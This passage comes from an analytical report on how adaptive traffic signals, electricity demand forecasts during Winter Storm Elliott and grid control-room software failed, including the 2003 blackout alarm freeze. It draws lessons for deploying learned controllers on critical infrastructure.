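- a lack of benefits, combined with hardware and software faults.

One agency kept part of its system but returned most of the signals to actuated control. The agencies gave too few details to determine how much any one detector fault contributed or how long it had lasted.

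About 73% of users would install the same system again, including about 90% of those with 50 or more adaptive intersections but only 47% of those with fewer. The National Academies suggest that large deployments get more staff, more money and more attention from suppliers. That is plausible, but the groups are small. The percentages would fit 23 of 26 large users and 7 of 15 small ones, and with groups of that size, two or three different answers would have changed the lower figure a good deal. Cities that were happy with a small system may also have expanded it, so satisfaction may have led to larger systems as well as resulted from them.

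### Learned signals since 2020

Researchers usually build learned signal controllers by reinforcement learning. In a traffic simulator, a program tries out actions, receives a score for each result (higher for shorter delays, for instance) and learns to choose the actions that score well.

Such controllers were not yet in use on real streets in 2022, according to *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of the obstacles to using them. Many researchers assumed that the controller would have the position and speed of every vehicle. The review cites an earlier count in which 67% of papers named no specific source for their traffic data. Some groups were working towards deployment. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) combined a realistic simulation with a separate logic unit that keeps the learned controller within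 safety and legal rules.

Two studies from 2026 still rely on simulation for their results. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, a learned controller at one simulated intersection cut average delay by 46.3% compared with fixed-time control and by 34.4% compared with actuated control. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* used a stronger baseline, an actuated signal with optimised settings, and found reductions of 11% to 31% depending on the movement. It leaves imperfect data and sensor failures to future research, although it describes both as common in real deployments.

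Other researchers have simulated sensor failures. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) warns that such failures can disrupt a learned controller. Earlier experiments, which *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) summarises, found that a controller can cope quite well if its training included them. This is encouraging, but several of the methods that *The Real Deal* describes use random noise or random detector failures, whereas the worst Oregon loops had large errors in one direction. A controller that has learned to average out random noise could still give too little green time to a side road whose detector always misses half the vehicles.

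Learned traffic control has reached real roads in forms other than traffic signals. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) concerns motorway speed limits. It also describes a November 2022 test that put learned controllers in 100 vehicles on a motorway in Nashville.

Surtrac, one of two commercial signal systems that often come up in discussions of AI in traffic, began at Carnegie Mellon University, which tested it at nine intersections in Pittsburgh. Each signal plans its own phases from the vehicles approaching it and the outflows projected for neighbouring signals (US DOT, 2013). That makes Surtrac an adaptive case unless a record identifies a component fitted to data. Miovision (2023), which sells Surtrac, reports that a pilot in Peterborough, Ontario, cut delay by 41.3% and split failures, in which a green is too short to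 clear the queue, by 46.4%. A study commissioned by Florida's transport department found that adaptive signals reduced travel time by 9.36% overall on eight corridors (US DOT, *Implementation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Florida*, 2021). The two results are closer than they look, because delay is only part of a trip and a large cut in delay can be a modest cut in travel time. Still, a seller's case study of one city is weaker evidence than a commissioned study of eight corridors, and is unlikely to list faults.

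Google's Green Light can more plausibly be described as machine learning, but it only recommends changes to existing signal plans, which city engineers can put into effect. It uses AI and driving data from Google Maps to model traffic, and a broken loop detector would not directly distort that data. By May 2025 it was running in 18 cities, including at 114 intersections in Boston, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025).

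The main published result, a potential reduction in stops of up to 30%, comes from Google itself. Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI* explains that the figure is based on before-and-after comparisons in 2022 and 2023 tests, and that the emissions savings are modelled. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, a researcher named Liu, who developed another signal-timing tool, says such figures depend on the baseline. Liu's tool cut stops by up to 30% in Birmingham, Michigan, where the old timings were out of date. Most of the 70 intersections behind Google's figure had no adaptive control either. Google gives each city reports on the effects there, so a request to one of those cities might turn up a recommendation that engineers rejected or reversed.

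None of these accounts describes a failure of a traffic signal controlled by machine learning. They are mostly simulations and sellers' results, so the absence of failures is weak evidence of how often such signals fail. A separate search, including Chinese-language and municipal records, is needed to establish whether and how city-scale systems in China and reinforcement learning trials on real streets have failed.

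### Maintenance or algorithm?

Defenders of adaptive signals can argue that the algorithms worked but agencies did not support them adequately. The National Academies largely agree, attributing complaints such as skipped phases more to missing expertise, weak local support and hardware problems than to the control logic.

There is good evidence that the detectors were at fault. On US 421, new detector cards restored the flow of traffic without a redesign of the controller. In the worked example, the rule gives the right answer once the detector counts properly. The gap between large and small deployments also suggests that resources matter.

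But the harm a broken detector does depends partly on the system's design. The National Academies found that systems which react less to short-term detector readings cope better with minor faults, though they can be slow to follow real changes in traffic. Surtrac's developers, according to *The Real Deal*, expected errors in queue measurements. They compared counts from two sets of detectors to correct underestimates, and accepted overestimates because those give the algorithm some extra time. The example shows why that is sensible. If the side road's detector counts every vehicle twice, the main road still gets 54 seconds and needs only 45, so no queue forms, whereas halving the count creates one.

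Staffing is also hard to separate from the system. Many agencies bought adaptive signals to reduce the work of retiming them, then found they needed more skilled engineers than before. A small city that can't hire the staff a controller needs to work well has a reason not to buy it, whoever is to blame when it fails.

The reply is mostly right about what broke first, but the algorithm may still be partly responsible for what followed. An investigator could separate the detector's effect from the algorithm's by replaying the recorded traffic with the missed vehicles added back. If the side road then gets its 22.5 seconds, the detector caused the bad timing. The replay would not settle whether the controller should have been designed to flag a count that had suddenly halved. That design question would be the same if the timing rule were learned.

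## Electricity demand forecasts in weather the models had not seen

Unlike traffic agencies, grid operators have published accounts of learned systems that went wrong. In December 2022, several of their demand forecasts were too low during the same winter storm. The operators' reviews let readers roughly distinguish errors in the models, the weather forecasts, the surrounding software and staff's manual adjustments.

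### From weather data to a published forecast

PJM starts forecasting demand six days ahead, using hourly weather predictions from three commercial suppliers for 28 weather stations. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), it averages the three suppliers' predictions, giving more weight to suppliers that have performed well. Several models trained on three years of data use the averaged weather predictions to produce separate demand forecasts, which are combined in a second weighted average. The models update every hour as new measurements arrive.

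Blending forecasts helps when some models are too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel, but it can't correct an error that all the models share. If three models forecast 124,000, 126,000 and 129,000 MW and demand reaches 136,000 MW, every weighted average of the three is at least 7,000 MW too low.

PJM staff adjust the models' next-day forecast by hand. They look at the weather and recent errors, correct for each model's known biases, and agree a final figure with the control room. Holidays get extra attention because schools and businesses close and people change their habits. At least two days before a holiday, the team checks how far off the models' forecasts were on the same holiday in earlier years and works out a correction. The published forecast therefore combines fitted models with human judgement, and errors can come from either.

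Other operators have published less about their methods. A spokesperson for MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, told S&P Global (2023) that the industry relies heavily on historical data to train its forecasting models. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers the plains north of Texas, combines systems from two suppliers with its own. ERCOT builds its main models with software from Itron and keeps outside suppliers' forecasts as a backup. Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak load of the nine North American grid operators, so a faulty release could affect several of them at once.

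PJM and MISO clearly used learned models, and ERCOT did too, though the evidence is slightly thinner. Woodfin (2023), ERCOT's head of system operations, told its board in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott* that the poor forecasts were partly due to a lack of historical demand data for such cold weather. Such a gap would matter only to models that depend on past demand. None of these accounts gives the type of model, so it is impossible to tell whether any forecast was too low because a decision tree could not predict demand above the highest in its training data.

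### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott reached the central United States by 21 December 2022 and covered most of the east on 23 and 24 December. The National Weather Service had warned on 14 December of severe cold, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint investigation by the federal energy regulator and the reliability body. But the temperature fell unusually fast. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies power in Tennessee and parts of the surrounding states, recorded a drop of 46°F (26°C) in five hours.

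Many operators try to keep forecast error near or below 3%. The table shows how far the day-ahead forecasts of peak demand fell short.

| Operator and day | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Shortfall | Share of actual | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 5,883 MW | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | 5,883 MW | 5.6% | 5.9% |
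| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 9,042 MW | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 9,390 MW | 7.2% | 7.7% |

The last two columns differ because one gives the shortfall as a percentage of the forecast and the other as a percentage of actual demand, which was higher. Press accounts often confuse the two. S&P Global describes ERCOT's demand as 8% higher than forecast, but demand was 8.7% higher than forecast, and the forecast was 8.0% lower than demand. The forecast errors below are percentages of actual demand unless otherwise stated.

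The ERCOT and MISO forecasts come from S&P Global, and the two shortfalls are identical to the megawatt. This could be a coincidence. MISO's own January review put its error at 5.5%, close to the figure in the table, but each number is worth checking against the operator's data before relying on it.

Accounts of PJM's peak on 23 December also disagree. PJM's report gives 136,010 MW, while S&P Global cites a spokesperson for roughly 140,500 MW. The table uses PJM's figure, which comes from a later and fuller analysis. That figure includes demand response, the cuts in use that customers made at PJM's request, because the forecast was meant to predict demand without them. The press figure is 10.6% above a forecast of 127,000 MW, but the percentage published with it was 8%. Sotkiewicz's slides on PJM's performance also support the lower figure. The percentage errors they list in successive forecasts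 for 18:00 that day imply an actual demand of about 136,200 MW.

The higher figure may have been an early estimate. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*, published in January 2023, put demand 10% above the forecast. PJM's demand on 7 January 2014 was 140,510 MW, so someone could also have copied the wrong line from a list of records. PJM's report is itself inconsistent about the peak on 24 December. Its account of the day gives an evening peak of about 136,000 MW, but its forecasting section gives 131,113 MW as the peak for the whole day. The table uses 131,113 MW because PJM compares that figure directly with the forecast.

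SPP told S&P Global that its peak forecasts during the storm had a 9% error, but the article doesn't give the forecast in megawatts or the figure the percentage is based on. SPP thought its models had too little historical data on extreme wind chill. The models may also have lowered the forecast to account for snow and ice that never came.

New England's operator predicted its peak almost exactly. Its spokesperson could not attribute this to any one cause, but suggested that temperatures there were less unusual, so the models had more comparable days in their data. The comparison supports the view that unfamiliar weather caused much of the error elsewhere, though New England homes also depend less on electric heating, which would have made demand there easier to forecast in any case.

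### Why PJM's forecast was too low

PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which covers only three winters. The cold on 23 December was outside that sample. In some areas the temperature fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, compared with a previous record of 22°F (12°C) in 2014. The cold also arrived on the Friday before Christmas, and PJM had very little data on extreme cold during holidays.

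Demand of 136,010 MW roughly matched the peak that planners had expected for an average winter, and it was outside PJM's ten highest winter days. But demand is normally much lower so close to Christmas. Even the lowest demand on 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

PJM had records of comparable demand that its models did not use. The six highest winter peaks in Sotkiewicz's list all occurred between January 2014 and January 2019, before the training data began. Operators have good reason to use recent data, because drift makes old records misleading, but a three-year window can miss cold that comes once in five or ten years. A longer window might have reduced the error, though it would still have included few cold Christmases.

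Staff adjustments improved the forecast for 23 December and probably worsened the one for the 24th. On 22 December, forecasters and dispatchers raised the forecast for the 23rd from 124,600 to 127,000 MW, which removed about a fifth of the error. The preliminary peak forecast for the 24th was 124,000 MW. On the morning of the 23rd, demand was running below forecast, and the team concluded that people were already using less power because of the holiday and would continue to do so. The final forecast for the 24th was about 2,300 MW lower, at 121,723 MW, but demand reached 131,113 MW.

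The conclusion was reasonable, given that PJM's holiday forecasts had tended to be too high. The team had changed its methods in recent years to correct for this. But the cold front was still moving into the region that morning, so low demand at 09:00 was weak evidence of what demand would be that evening. If the team's judgement accounts for the whole reduction, it caused about a quarter of the error on the 24th, and the models and weather forecasts caused the rest.

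The forecast also rose too slowly. Sotkiewicz's slides show that at 05:45 on 23 December, PJM's demand forecast for 18:00 that day was 125,475 MW, and it had not changed by 11:45. By 17:45 it had risen to 130,409 MW but was still 4.3% too low.

PJM considered whether drift could explain the error. If many households had switched to electric heating since 2019, the same cold would produce more demand than the models predicted. Staff checked federal heating statistics and found no shift large enough to explain the error. That leaves conditions outside the training data as the main explanation for the models' contribution to the error.

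PJM could not have foreseen the problem from its recent record. FERC and NERC found that its daily peak error exceeded 3% on only one day between 1 and 23 December. That day must have been the 23rd, so every earlier forecast that month had met the target.

### ERCOT's double-counted holiday

ERCOT faced the same cold and the same holiday, and its forecasting software also had a fault. On 6 December 2022, ERCOT began using a new version of Itron's forecasting software, which was meant to improve forecasts of extreme weather and let ERCOT choose among more weather models. The new version also changed how the software applied holidays. According to ERCOT's public review of the storm (ERCOT, 2023), this change caused the models to subtract the usual holiday drop in demand twice.

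Suppose a model expects 70,000 MW on a cold working day and 4,000 MW less on a holiday. The correct holiday forecast is 66,000 MW, and the faulty one is 62,000 MW. Both versions forecast 70,000 MW on the working day. ERCOT could therefore have compared the new software with actual demand every day in early December and found nothing wrong. The fault would have appeared only when the forecasts reached the Christmas period.

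ERCOT staff found the fault in the days before the storm because the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were "obviously too low". ERCOT does not mention an alarm or say what day this was. It switched to backup models from outside suppliers. The backup forecasts were also too low, but ERCOT judged them better than the faulty ones.

Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, told a working group in February 2023 that the backup models, from General Electric, could use only one weather supplier and had larger errors than the main Itron models would have had if they had been working. General Electric replied that grid operators can rely on its software even in extreme weather. ERCOT's staff had caught the fault in time, but they had to enter the storm with their second-best forecast. Weak backups are a wider problem, discussed further under fallbacks.

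"This was not an issue with the software," Itron's director of forecasting, Frank Monforte, told S&P Global. He understood that ERCOT had chosen other forecasts because it had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly. ERCOT's review, however, attributes the double counting to a change in the supplier's software.

Both accounts could be partly right. If the new version subtracted a holiday effect automatically and ERCOT's models already included one, each part would have worked as designed, but the two together would have given a wrong forecast. Neither company has confirmed this. Either way, ERCOT put the software into service without a test that revealed the problem. One of its planned corrections was to add holidays and other unusual days to its upgrade tests.

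The double-counting fault probably explains less of ERCOT's published error than it first appears to. The largest known day-ahead miss was for 22 December, but the review describes the double counting as a problem for the 23rd and 24th. The weather input for the 22nd was wrong, because the cold front reached the major cities several hours earlier than forecast and temperatures fell further. For the 23rd and 24th, ERCOT was using the backup, so the fault affected those forecasts mostly by taking the better models out of service.

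The forecasts for 08:00 on Christmas Day changed a great deal as the day approached.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for 25 December | Error, as share of actual demand |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December | 47,961 MW | 21.2% too low |
| 21 December | 50,523 MW | 17.0% too low |
| 22 December | 56,804 MW | 6.7% too low |
| 23 December | 59,128 MW | 2.9% too low |
| 24 December | 58,262 MW | 4.3% too low |

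Actual demand was 60,870 MW, and the forecast of 20 December was about four-fifths of that. The jump of more than 6,000 MW between the second and third forecasts could have come from the switch to the backup, a colder weather forecast or both. ERCOT's review does not date the switch, so the cause cannot be determined from the forecasts alone.

The third cause on Woodfin's list was the lack of comparable data. Only one storm in the previous 15 years had been colder, Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, and ERCOT had cut off customers during that storm to prevent a wider collapse. Meters recorded a peak of 69,812 MW, but ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached 76,819 MW if everyone had had power. A model trained on the meter readings would have learned to predict about 7,000 MW too little demand in extreme cold.

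The measurements from Elliott may have a similar, smaller flaw. Bitcoin mines and other large flexible customers cut their use from 1,530 to 130 MW during the peak on 23 December, mostly in response to high prices. If the forecast assumed these customers would keep running, it underestimated everyone else's demand by about 1,400 MW more than the published error suggests. Anyone retraining a model on data from that day would need to add the cuts back, as PJM did with its demand response.

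ERCOT's reserves never fell below 4,052 MW during the storm, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares an emergency. Woodfin told the board that the low forecasts had not affected reliability because operators had prepared for more demand than the models projected. The wholesale price briefly reached $4,467 per MWh on the morning of the 23rd, but it never exceeded $155 on the other three days of the storm. A better forecast might have reduced that spike, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

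### Forecast error and missing power plants

PJM came much closer to cutting off customers, mainly because power plants failed. It entered 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity and a forecast peak of 127,000 MW, which left roughly 31,000 MW to spare. The forecast error used up 9,000 MW of that, but PJM would still have had about 22,000 MW to spare if the plants had run as their owners promised.

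About 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable on the morning of 24 December, five times the forecast error. (Energy Connects reported 57,000 MW in January 2023, an early figure that PJM's final report does not support.) Equipment froze or broke down, and gas supplies ran short. PJM also could not refill the reservoirs of its pumped-storage plants overnight. PJM received less than an hour's notice, or none, for 92% of the forced outages.

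PJM called on emergency generation, cut exports to its neighbours and asked the public to save power. It also called on demand response, but on the 24th customers delivered only about 2,400 of the 7,400 MW it expected. PJM did not disconnect any customers to protect the rest of the grid, a step the industry calls load shedding.

Operators in the south-east had to shed more than 5,400 MW of load in total. FERC and NERC call this the largest controlled disconnection recorded in the eastern grid. At the worst point, failures during the storm had put 90,500 MW of generation in the east out of service. The investigators traced 96% of these failures, by number, to freezing, fuel problems, and mechanical or electrical faults. Most of the affected operators had also underestimated demand, and several had counted on buying power from neighbours who were also short.

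A perfect forecast might not have changed PJM's plans very much. On the evening of 23 December, about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants were idle because it was too late to call them. An accurate forecast the day before could have given PJM a reason to start them. But even with a forecast of 136,000 MW, the planned margin would have looked ample unless PJM had also foreseen the plant failures. PJM's day-ahead market also schedules plants mainly to meet buyers' bids. PJM uses the demand forecast mostly in a later reliability check, which added only 3,168 MW for that day.

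The forecast error made the emergency worse. On the afternoon of the 23rd, demand rose faster than PJM could increase generation, while plants kept going offline. By 17:34 supply was almost 3,000 MW short of what PJM needed to stay in balance. PJM called on its fastest reserves five times in two days, four times because demand was rising while plants were failing. PJM could have managed an extra 9,000 MW of demand on most winter days, but on this one the extra demand used reserves that PJM needed to replace the failed plants.

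### The 2020 lockdowns

Demand changed for a very different reason during the COVID-19 lockdowns. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that weekday peak demand in PJM's region fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, but does not state the baseline. This is a fall in demand rather than a forecast error, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages for Elliott. The authors, all from PJM, use it as an example of how a model's performance can decline over time.

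The 2020 lockdowns caused concept drift, because the same temperature on the same weekday now came with lower demand. This change lasted for months, whereas the cold of Winter Storm Elliott passed in a few days. It would also usually have made forecasts too high, which wastes money on running unneeded plants but seldom threatens the supply.

A long training window makes such a change harder to follow. A crude model might forecast the average demand of the past 36 months. If demand fell from 100,000 to 90,000 MW and stayed there, that model would still forecast 99,167 MW three months later. Real models are much better than this, but forecasting demand during the lockdowns required a short training window, while forecasting it during Elliott required one long enough to include rare cold.

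Recent errors were also more useful for correcting forecasts in 2020 than in 2022. If a forecast is too high every weekday for two weeks, it makes sense to subtract the average error. PJM's team used similar reasoning on the morning of 23 December 2022, when demand was running low, and the correction made the next day's forecast worse. A forecaster has to decide whether an error comes from a lasting change or from weather that is about to change, and a few hours of data may fit both explanations.

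Walter and colleagues add that gradual decline makes it hard to choose when to retrain a model or switch to a backup. Alarms and dashboards help only if somebody has time to act on them. PJM had already abandoned a promising machine-learning forecast of power exchanges with its neighbours because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model.

### What changed before Winter Storm Fern

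After Elliott, ERCOT listed four corrections to its forecasting. Besides the better upgrade tests, it planned to buy a new external forecast as a backup, develop models specifically for extreme cold and obtain more weather models. A spokesperson told S&P Global in 2023 that the holiday fault had been fixed. ERCOT's later storm report does not mention whether it completed the other changes.

PJM hired an independent party to look for ways to improve its forecasting, and it began reviewing when to schedule extra reserves. In October 2023 it told members it was preparing to carry out the FERC and NERC recommendations, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info*. The improvements it later announced mostly concerned power plants and included better communication and stricter reporting and testing. New England's operator said it would include more cities in its weather forecasts, although its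 peak forecast had been accurate.

FERC and NERC concluded that, several days before extreme cold, operators should plan for a wider range of outcomes, including higher demand, plant failures and trouble in neighbouring regions. Such planning would help even if the models did not improve. ERCOT had done something similar during Winter Storm Elliott by preparing for more demand than its models forecast.

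Winter Storm Fern brought extreme cold and freezing rain to Texas in January 2026. Electricity demand was high but lower than ERCOT had originally forecast. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes the difference to cloud cover, which kept parts of northern and coastal Texas slightly warmer than expected, and to widespread closures of schools and businesses, which reduced demand, especially during the day. There were no systemwide power cuts, and ERCOT did not have to declare an emergency or ask customers to save power.

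Both reasons resemble causes of the 2022 errors, but in the opposite direction. During Elliott, the weather was colder than forecast, and the models lowered their demand estimates too much for the holiday. During Fern, it was warmer than forecast in places, and closures reduced demand more than ERCOT had allowed for. The forecasts for both storms did not predict well how severe weather would change people's routines.

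The lower demand is weak evidence that ERCOT's models had improved. An ERCOT spokesperson said in 2023 that its day-ahead forecasts are usually higher than actual demand because it prefers to be cautious. The smooth operation is also weak evidence. By 2026 Texas required power plants to prepare for extreme weather, and ERCOT held more reserves, could start plants earlier and had a new market system that used batteries better. Those measures would have protected customers from a fairly large forecast error in either direction. ERCOT's report on Fern does not give the forecast or the error in megawatts, so nobody can compare the two storms' forecasts from the published record.

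## Control-room failures the operators could not see

A demand forecast that is too low becomes obvious once the demand arrives, but faults in control-room software can be harder to notice because operators depend on that software to see the grid. In three North American incidents, programs stopped working or produced bad results while the control room appeared to be running normally. All three are comparison cases, but a learned controller would use the same measurements and go through similar updates.

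### How operators see the grid

SCADA systems collect readings from power plants and substations every few seconds to every few minutes. Because the readings contain errors and do not cover every line, many operators also run a state estimator. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official investigation of the 2003 blackout, this program combines the available readings with a mathematical model of the network, including which lines are in service. It then estimates the voltage at each connection point and the power flow on each line.

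Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines carry it out. The meters read 100 MW in, and 62 and 44 MW out. Ignoring losses, the power going in must equal the power coming out, so the readings disagree by 6 MW. If all three meters are equally reliable, the estimator looks for flows *a*, *b* and *c* that minimise

(*a* − 100)² + (*b* − 62)² + (*c* − 44)², with *a* = *b* + *c*.

The answer is 102 MW in, and 60 and 42 MW out, which changes each reading by 2 MW. A much larger disagreement would suggest a broken meter or a mistake in the network model, and the program might then label its solution unreliable or find no solution.

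Operators feed the estimate into a second program, contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of individual lines and plants. The program warns operators if losing one would overload the rest of the grid.

When an estimator finds no solution, operators can see that something is wrong. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) recommends giving operators and support staff clear guidance and training on troubleshooting such failures. A believable but wrong solution is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to troubleshoot it.

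### FirstEnergy's frozen alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The utility's alarm program had stopped working nearly two hours before the blackout spread. The times below are from the task force's investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program freezes shortly afterwards. |
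| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it. |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails, and a backup server takes over. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails. |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects. |
| 15:08 | Support staff restart the main server, but the alarm program is still frozen. |
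| 15:32 | The second major line disconnects. |
| 15:41 | The third major line disconnects. |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells support staff about the alarm problem. |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects, and the failure starts to spread out of control. |

The program had stalled while processing a single alarm. New data piled up behind it until the memory set aside for them overflowed. The rest of the system generally kept collecting valid measurements, and AEP and MISO, the regional coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, continued to receive them. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the grid by going through their displays one at a time, but they did not know they needed to.

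The operators had clues that their systems had failed. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), they would normally have seen scores of routine alarms during the period when none appeared. While the servers were down, the pens on several paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. When AEP called about the line that had briefly disconnected, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it did not match the control room's own screens.

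Backup equipment did not help, because the alarm program was still frozen when it moved to the second server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to support staff, who did not tell the operators. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room whether alarms were arriving. NERC concluded that a full test would have exposed the fault then, three minutes after the first major line was lost.

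The two investigations differ slightly on how long the fault went unnoticed. The task force's times give 88 minutes between the last alarm and the operator's report, while NERC says more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect a problem. "About an hour and a half" is precise enough for an incident record.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. Overgrown trees disconnected the three lines, and FirstEnergy did not routinely analyse what would happen if it lost another. But NERC counts the operators' lack of awareness as a necessary cause alongside the trees. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that the grid could have withstood any of them until the first major line disconnected. By 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that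 may have been too late. Working alarms would therefore have given operators roughly 40 minutes to act.

MISO might have warned FirstEnergy, but its state estimator was out of action for most of the afternoon. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with a large error, because its network model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst stopped the program from running automatically every five minutes while he or she investigated, corrected the line's status, and obtained good results by 13:07. The analyst then went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on.

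Staff discovered this at about 14:40. When they restored the automatic runs, the estimator failed again because another line had disconnected at 14:02. An operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, and a call to PJM corrected the error nearly an hour after the automatic runs resumed. The estimator was fully back at 16:04, two minutes before the failure began to spread.

The forgotten switch shows how a changed parameter can cause a failure. The estimator had just passed a manual test, but a separate setting kept it from running.

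### A state estimator that used old measurements

NERC published lesson LL20220403 in April 2022. After a company deployed a new network model, a software problem allowed its state estimator to keep producing solutions from power measurements that had stopped updating. The contingency analysis depended on those solutions, so it was testing an outdated state of the grid.

An estimator checks readings against each other, so it works well for one bad meter but may miss the fault when many readings become outdated together. In the substation example, suppose all three meters stop at 102, 60 and 42 MW, and the real flows then rise to 150, 90 and 60 MW. The old readings still agree, so the estimator reports no error. If only the incoming meter had stopped, the readings would be 102 MW in and 150 MW out, and the 48 MW disagreement would be easy to detect.

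It is unclear how closely the real case resembled the example, because NERC calls the result a "questionable solution" without specifying how many measurements had stopped. NERC's summary and the slides PJM prepared for its members in May 2022 both omit how long the fault lasted and who found it. Anyone coding the case should look for both details in the full lesson, because without them the case is not evidence of how long such a fault can stay hidden.

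The supplier provided a workaround. The company then built a test copy of its live system and added alerts for measurements that stop changing.

Slides from NERC (2023) on real-time grid assessment include two questions that apply directly to this case: how a company distinguishes a data problem from a model problem, and when it can no longer rely on its state estimator. Both are difficult to answer from the estimator's output alone. In the example with three stopped meters, the output would look better than on an ordinary day, when small meter errors always leave some disagreement.

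### An update that sent invalid instructions

The alarm program and the state estimator informed people, who then decided what to do, but automatic generation control directly sends power plants new set points to keep supply and demand in balance. It bases these on the area control error, which is the difference between the area's actual and agreed exchange of power with its neighbours, corrected for the grid's frequency.

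Lesson LL20230901, which NERC published in September 2023, describes a company that updated its grid model every quarter. After one update, automatic generation control sent invalid set points to the company's power plants, and the area control error moved outside its expected range.

The cause was a mistake in translating the model from one system to another. The company used one supplier's software to manage the model, another supplier's control-room platform, and a custom tool it had built itself. PJM's slides on the lesson refer to a "zero MW set point issue", which suggests that plants received instructions to produce no power.

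The company went back to its previous model while it investigated. Operators warned neighbouring companies, cut the power used for pumping and made group calls telling plants to increase their output. These actions all address a shortage of power, which fits the zero-megawatt instructions. Staff later found and fixed the mistake so that they could use the new model.

This fault was easier to notice than the others because it had a physical effect that operators already measured. However, the slides and NERC's summary do not give the time between the update and the first sign of trouble, or between that sign and the return to the old model. Operators also could not identify the cause from the abnormal area control error alone, because a plant breakdown or a sudden rise in demand could have moved it too.

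| Question | Frozen alarms | Stopped measurements | Invalid set points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the component act or advise? | Advised | Advised | Acted |
| What failed first? | Alarm program | Estimator software, after a new network model | Translation of an updated model |
| How long until detection? | About 90 minutes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who or what noticed? | Control-room operators | Not stated | Abnormal area control error |
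| What took over? | Nothing | Supplier's workaround | Previous model and manual instructions |

### What carries over to learned controllers

Learned controllers depend on their inputs in almost the same way. A learned controller that received the stale measurements would keep producing outputs for the earlier state of the grid, and those outputs could be entirely sensible for that state. Because the measurements were recently correct, a test for conditions outside the training data would probably find nothing unusual.

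A program can be running without working properly. FirstEnergy's support staff checked that the processes had started, but not that alarms were reaching the operators. Staff who restart the server that runs a learned model could make the same mistake if they check only that the model returns a number.

Spare copies also offer little protection against a faulty update, because they share it. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes how a weekly software update in December 2019 stopped a critical task at one of two fully redundant control centres, and four minutes later at the other. One modified line of code caused both failures. Two copies of a badly retrained model would likewise give the same bad answers, even on servers far apart.

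Learned controllers differ most in how faults can be found. PJM's slides recommend comparing the databases field by field before a major model release, including fields that have never caused trouble. This works for a grid model because each entry has a meaning. If a plant's maximum output was 100 MW last quarter and is 0 MW now, an engineer can ask whether anyone meant to change it. Retraining a neural network can change thousands of internal numbers at once, and an engineer has no specification to check them against, because nobody chose the old values or knows what the new ones should be.

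Engineers can still test how the model behaves. The slides also recommend running applications on the new model in a test environment to see whether the results are similar or better. For a learned controller, this means running the old and new versions on the same past conditions and investigating large differences. But the test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. A comparison made only on ordinary working days would have missed ERCOT's double-counted holiday.

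Some simple checks are still possible without a specification. Plant X in Ma's toy grid can produce between 50 and 100 MW once it is running, so software could reject an instruction to run it at 0 MW, whether the instruction came from a fitted model or a translation error. But an instruction to produce 60 MW when the grid needs 90 would pass this check. An engineer could work through an ordinary optimiser's equations to show that 90 was the right answer, but would have to compare a fitted model's output with a separate calculation or wait to see what happened.

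This difference is easy to overstate, because the alarm program, the estimator and the generation control software each had a clear job and still failed in service. A specification helps only if somebody checks the running system against it. At FirstEnergy, that check could have been as simple as asking an operator whether any alarms had come in.

### Do learned controllers act directly on live grids?

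Grid companies already use automatic generation control, software that instructs power plants without asking a person first. Using a machine-learning model in that role would be a much newer step, and the records discussed so far include no example on a live grid. ERCOT's learned tools inform its staff. In the NERC survey described earlier, no company had gone beyond testing machine learning for writing switching orders, the survey task closest to direct control.

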